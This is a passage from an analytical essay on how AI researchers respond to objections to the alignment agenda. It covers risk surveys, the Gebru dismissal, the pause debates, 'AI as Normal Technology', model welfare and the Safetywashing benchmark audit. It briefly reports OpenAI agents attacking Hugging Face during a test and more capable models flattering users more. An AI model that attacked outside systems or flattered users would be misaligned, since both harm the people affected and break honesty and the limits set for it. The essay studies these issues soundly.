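A much-quoted series of surveys gives a more alarming picture. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked researchers for forecasts since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest round. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. The results came out in September 2026.

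Researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. With three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) describes, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording.

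O'Donovan and colleagues had already objected to this approach in discussing the 2023 round. They wrote that an organisation focused on existential risk had asked people to put a number on that risk, and that doing so hides how uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the problem. AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ* by pointing out that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that four different wordings produced similar answers. This is a decent reply to the suspicion that one odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't answer the complaint that AI Impacts chose the subject.

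Answers about the future can also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, at the median. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median year was 2098. The two dates ought to be fairly close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

The sampling has gaps too. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to take part. The same could be true of the London survey, which had a lower response rate.

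The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher might put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 10% and the chance that AI is spreading false news this year at 95%, and name false news as their greatest worry. The London survey measures which problem comes to mind first, while the AI Impacts survey measures how seriously people take a particular problem when someone else raises it. A default framing ought to come to mind readily, and in the London survey neither extinction nor alignment did.

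The best figure on alignment itself comes from the 2023 AI Impacts round. Respondents read Russell's short summary of why advanced AI might pursue the wrong objective, and 41% called this a very important problem. That is considerable support for an argument that only 4% raised unprompted in the London survey.

Specialists in AI risk don't agree on a main danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts through invitations, colleagues' nominations and professional networks, and required experience or publications in the subject. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the experts picked their top three concerns from a list of 24, the two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power, picked by 23.5%. Random picks would have given each concern 12.5%.

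All these studies predate the incidents of summer 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but most still thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and its effects on society. With so few respondents, the survey is only weak evidence that the attack on Hugging Face did not lead most researchers to see misalignment as the main risk.

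### How many researchers know the ideas

Before the reading experiment, Field asked the experts how well they knew terms from alignment research and from ordinary machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. He ran the survey during a summer fellowship, apparently in 2024.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
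| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency to seek things like self-preservation whatever the goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: what humanity would want if wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The paper's abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it. Some 43% of the experts also had little or no knowledge of a more ordinary term, "empirical risk minimisation", the standard textbook account of what a learning program does when it reduces its average error on the training data. More of them knew about the alignment problem than about empirical risk minimisation.

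Respondents who knew the terms used in alignment research tended to worry more, so Field thinks that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the study, who knew the terms and worried a lot. And people who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

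If Field is right, sceptics and alignment researchers have had little contact, so most sceptics have not rejected the alignment framing and the researchers have not refused to hear them. But some of the written comments suggest real disagreement. One expert thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations rather than evil machines, and another feared slow damage to society, such as growing inequality, more than a rogue system. Teaching these experts what instrumental convergence means would probably not change their minds.

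### Well funded, much cited and unfamiliar

A framing can attract a lot of money and many citations even if few researchers work on it, so it can look much stronger in grant records and citation databases than in surveys. Suppose 60 of a field's 1,000 researchers work on safety, which is about safety's share of conference papers in 2025. If they receive half of a large foundation's grants and often cite one another, they will look powerful in any study of funding or citations, even though the other 940 may work on medical images or machine translation and never need to read their papers.

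Researchers can also cite a paper for its technique without sharing its purpose. Someone who trains a model on human preferences to write better code will probably cite the InstructGPT paper, but doesn't need an opinion on whether advanced AI will pursue the wrong goals. Field's figures are consistent with this, because far more people knew the name of the problem than the theory behind it.

Both large surveys probably missed many of the people who use the word "alignment" every day. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it draws on, and most of the London respondents worked in universities. Surveys also give equal weight to answers from a doctoral student and from the head of training at OpenAI, who decides how a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will behave. Researchers elsewhere who build on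 the companies' models inherit those decisions, even if they have never heard of scalable oversight.

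## Case reports: how particular objections were received

What happens after people publicly object to how companies build AI is the most direct evidence available on whether the alignment framing closes off questions. Five objections are documented well enough to follow. They include a paper that led to its author losing a job at Google and a complaint about safety research by people who work in the field.

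### "Stochastic Parrots" and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether language models could be too big. The paper pointed to the electricity used in training and to text collections too large for anyone to check for racist or sexist material. It also argued that such models string together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that readers see meaning there anyway. It recommended that developers weigh these problems before starting a project and collect no more data than they could document. The paper questioned whether companies should keep building larger models, an objection that had little to do with alignment.

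Both sides agree on most of what happened next. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She emailed back a list of conditions, including being told who had objected, and wrote that if Google did not meet them she would arrange a leaving date after her holiday. Google refused the conditions, said it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately, citing a critical message she had sent to an internal mailing list. Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He also said that she had given reviewers a day's notice instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias.

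Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving and offered to arrange a date, but that isn't the same as resigning on the spot, so her account of how her job ended seems closer to the truth. Dean's criticism of the paper may have had some merit. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised its business.

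About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, and the company later changed its rules for reviewing research and handling sensitive departures. Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company, and continued to build larger models.

The dispute made the paper famous. Thousands of researchers have cited it, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. The EU's AI Act now makes developers of general-purpose models document their energy use and publish a summary of their training data, although there is no evidence that legislators got either idea from the paper. The paper's claim that language models only string words together is harder to defend now than it was in 2021.

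Bristow and colleagues record a complaint that companies that punished people for raising ethical concerns now invest heavily in alignment. Gebru's case supports the claim about punishment. But the managers who overruled her weren't alignment researchers defending their own premises, so her case is better evidence about what employers tolerate than about alignment research.

### The call to slow down

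In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that same month.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 came from ethics researchers, who said it gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harm the industry was already doing. They included Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper "Stochastic Parrots" had itself questioned the race to build larger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. No major laboratory announced a pause.

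Companies usually defend continuing to build advanced models by saying that rivals would not stop and that safety researchers need such models to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers the second point. If a race leads a company to replace each generation of models after six months instead of a year, safety researchers have half as long to test each generation and use it in their own work. Competition also draws staff away from safety. The argument is convincing on this point, but it doesn't help a careful company whose rival reaches a dangerous level of capability first.

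In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted the danger but rejected the conclusion in his newsletter, Import AI. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026) calls it "an act of hubris or insanity" to think this technology carries no risk, but also describes building it as one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, two months after a similar call titled *Pacing the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that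 commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing his own company's delay of a model. His argument, that companies can act case by case, was reasonable. Donald Trump offered little argument. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026) reported that he rejected guardrails in general. Two weeks later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord he signed with technology companies dealt with controls and audits.

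New arguments can't explain much of Altman's change of tone since 2023, because the main ones were already in the letter. Two other possible explanations are that the person asking was now a competitor with something to lose, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. These are difficult to separate, but the dates fit the attack better. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, and Anthropic described a pause of its own on 31 August, both before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's wider pause in late September followed another incident with its agents.

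Amodei's proposal was also easier to accept than the letter's. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) had reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei's essay is consistent with that decision because he asks companies to slow down together, and the one step Anthropic took alone need not slow its development.

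### AI as normal technology

People who want to slow AI down and people who want to align it often both expect a superintelligence that could escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, and object to treating it like "a separate species".

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers find new methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits, and a better model removes few of them. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. They argue that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, which gives employers, regulators and users many chances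 to intervene. They also think people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, society can mostly do without solving the problem that alignment researchers are working on.

The attack on Hugging Face is awkward for this view because the agents did their damage during a test, not in a deployed product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation, an ordinary control of the kind they recommend, would have prevented it. But one of the world's best-resourced AI companies got isolation wrong, so it may be harder than they thought.

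Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, which they renamed after "AI as Normal Technology", that the essay was the most influential thing either of them had done. Aalborg University in Denmark assigned two of its four parts in a course on AI governance, and the World Bank hosts the slides of a talk Narayanan gave on it. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, thought the title could become a catchphrase. The journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. A year later, the institute that had published it also published *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026), which mocks writers for treating AGI as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions.

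Believers in superintelligence replied too. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, wrote a long rebuttal. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked him but thought most of it didn't address their argument. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. They replied that they had never thought biology fixed human ability, since people improve by using tools, including AI.

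They declined to answer him point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. But they did give their critics a full hearing. They had held eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them over the previous year, and were drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

Later evidence is less favorable to the prediction about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A gift to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so the prediction may still hold if read strictly.

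Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users were disappointed. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they argue that AI will change society slowly even if models improve quickly, so a disappointing model is no evidence for their view. The new readers may have misunderstood the essay.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to being one of them. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A commenter complained that the rebuttal repeated Alexander's, so the arguments on both sides are now familiar. People in charge of AI strategy in various industries told Narayanan and Kapoor that the essay matched how they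 already thought. There is no sign that the essay led any AI company to change its plans.

### Whether AI systems could be owed anything

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad question the assumption that only human interests count by considering what alignment would involve if some AI systems deserved moral consideration. Developers reshape a system's goals to suit themselves, monitor it, deceive it in tests and shut it down when they have a better one. Anyone who did these things to a person would need an extraordinary justification. Bradley and Saad conclude that it would be extremely hard to protect people from such systems without mistreating the systems. Not creating them would avoid the problem, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this is realistic.

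Anthropic took up the general subject of "model welfare", hiring a researcher, Kyle Fish, to work on it in 2024 and announcing a programme the following April. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a model) of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Fish told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of a current model being conscious at about 15%.

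Anthropic justified letting Claude end conversations by citing tests in which Claude avoided harmful tasks and showed what looked like distress. These tests are weak evidence of an inner life. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect it to avoid such tasks whether or not it feels anything.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, replied in August 2025 that such research was premature and dangerous. He feared that people would come to believe their chatbots were conscious and campaign for the chatbots' rights, and he wanted companies to avoid building systems that seem conscious. Users' devotion to Replika and GPT‑4o suggests he is right to worry. But a belief can have bad effects and still be true, and his advice could leave a conscious system with no way to show that it is conscious.

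Anthropic's measures cost it very little, because storing old models is cheap and few conversations are abusive enough to trigger the feature. The measures also don't address Bradley and Saad's main difficulty, since that would require Anthropic to stop shaping Claude's goals. There is no evidence that their paper in particular influenced the company. Still, Anthropic acted on a concern that most of the public would probably find eccentric, and no scandal forced it to. It may have helped that the people raising the concern were often close to the alignment community. The Oxford institute that issued Bradley and Saad's paper, for instance, had strong ties to effective altruism.

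### Does alignment research just improve the product?

The last objection is that alignment research makes better products and does little to reduce the danger that is supposed to justify it. In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai argued that companies' financial incentives often turn alignment into "product development in disguise". She pointed out that marketers used human feedback in focus groups long before AI companies did. She also thought that training on raters' preferences mostly teaches a chatbot to sound good, whereas the original fear was about what a model can do.

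Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested a related claim. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the objection came from within the field. By "safetywashing" they meant presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the results on a common scale.
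2. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, 0% means there is no relation, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. If four models come in the same order except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 80%.

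| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising very capable systems | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31% |
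| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Tests of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of ability. About half of all the safety benchmarks correlated highly with ability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The tests of bias were much easier to distinguish from tests of ability, although the safety community has often treated bias as marginal. The sycophancy result, from the year before GPT‑4o's faulty update, suggested that more capable models flattered users more.

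Ren and colleagues called "alignment theory" counterproductive and wanted to replace it with measurement. They used the term for the long chains of verbal argument that researchers use to decide what to study. Their list of "dubious intuitive arguments" opens with Russell's 2014 point about a system that pushes unconstrained variables to extremes. It also includes Dai's objection that alignment amounts to serving business.

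All 26 models that Ren and colleagues compared had already had some fine-tuning as chatbots, so the figures mostly show what extra capability adds after that. They don't show that preference training achieves nothing. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT model to the much larger GPT-3, which shows the effect of the training itself. Ren and colleagues can answer that the correlation on MT-Bench was still 64% among models without chat training, and that some of the best of these beat many chat models.

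Their conclusion about priorities also needs care. If larger models give more truthful answers anyway, safety researchers can reasonably work on something else, but a high correlation may only mean that the benchmark fails to capture the danger. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary on the Alignment Forum, and warn that correlations can change as models improve. One reader there asked what the reported "slope" meant, since the method section never explained it.

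Later researchers took the idea seriously and found complications. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent behaved unsafely. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's official measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A second measure is how often a model correctly recognises safe behaviour. Scores on this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20.

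That instability is a problem for *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a fund that would pay only for projects with a low enough correlation. A funder who had tested nine models could have rejected work that a funder who had tested 20 would have accepted. Another problem is that the correlation describes a benchmark and a set of models, and a project can discover something useful even if it uses a poor benchmark.

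Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. They also warned against reading too much into refusal rates. In their example, a model refuses 95% of hateful requests and 85% of sexual ones, but users make sexual requests about 42 times as often. By their formula, the model would answer about 130 times as many sexual requests as hateful ones, though their printed figure for sexual requests is lower than the formula gives.

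NeurIPS published the *Safetywashing* paper. Smart and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, quote Dai's complaint about disguised product development. Wang and colleagues report how their safety scores relate to capability, much as Ren and colleagues had recommended. These responses all come from researchers, and there is no comparable evidence that companies have stopped advertising benchmarks that mainly measure capability.

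### What got them a hearing

| Objection | Most direct reply | What changed | What helped most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models may be too big | Google rejected the paper and ended Gebru's employment | Google's review rules; public vocabulary | The dispute over her departure |
| Developers should slow down | Refusal in 2023; partial agreement in 2026 | Temporary pauses; a promise to admit evaluators | Incidents, then a chief executive's support |
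| AI is a normal technology | Alexander's rebuttal and moderated debates | Teaching and public debate | The argument, with some luck from GPT-5 |
| AI systems may deserve consideration | Anthropic's programme; Suleyman's criticism | Minor product features and promises | Supporters close to the field |
| Alignment research improves products | Academic audits and follow-up work | Some research practice | Measurements others could check |

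An objector's standing helps less reliably than one might expect. Gebru was one of the best-known people in her field, and the signatories of the 2023 letter included Russell and the prize-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kamala Harris had more standing than any of them when she challenged the agenda at Bletchley, and the agenda stayed the same. Amodei had an advantage because he could carry out part of what he was asking for.

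How much the objectors asked others to give up seems to have mattered more. Anthropic could store old models and researchers could report an extra correlation without giving up much, whereas companies would have lost a great deal from a six-month pause. Events changed this calculation in 2026, because companies by then also stood to lose a lot by carrying on.

Researchers who raise objections often limit what they ask for from the start. Dai wrote that she was not asking OpenAI or Anthropic to stop. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments and others could misuse alignment methods, but includes a section on why the research should not end, citing suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the greater danger from autonomous systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment could help malicious people control powerful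 AI, but also denies that this alone is a reason to give up. It suggests looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour.

These positions are sensible and probably sincere. But someone who thinks the research should end has little reason to write a paper for the people doing it, so the field's literature will make its critics look milder than they are overall.

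### Objections that left no record

Outsiders can trace these five objections because all of them became well known. If Gebru had quietly withdrawn her paper, nobody outside Google would have heard of the dispute. If 100 employees at various companies wrote papers that their managers disliked, and 95 dropped them while five resigned in protest, outsiders would know about only the five who resigned.

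Other objections go unseen by English readers because they were written in another language, and few find a volunteer translator. *Value Alignment Is a Pseudo Concept*, by Wang Huanchao of the research institute at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, criticises the whole idea of value alignment. It is available in English because a blogger put it through an AI translator, thinking it should "not only live within the Chinese internet". The blogger doesn't work in the field and disagreed with parts of the article, but strongly agreed that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment should not run in only one direction.

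Objections that managers or reviewers suppress tend to go unrecorded, which makes the field look more open than it is. But reporters are more likely to cover a researcher's dismissal than a polite seminar, so hostile receptions may be easier to find than friendly ones. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many papers their internal reviewers block each year, and on what subjects. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to ask for those figures.
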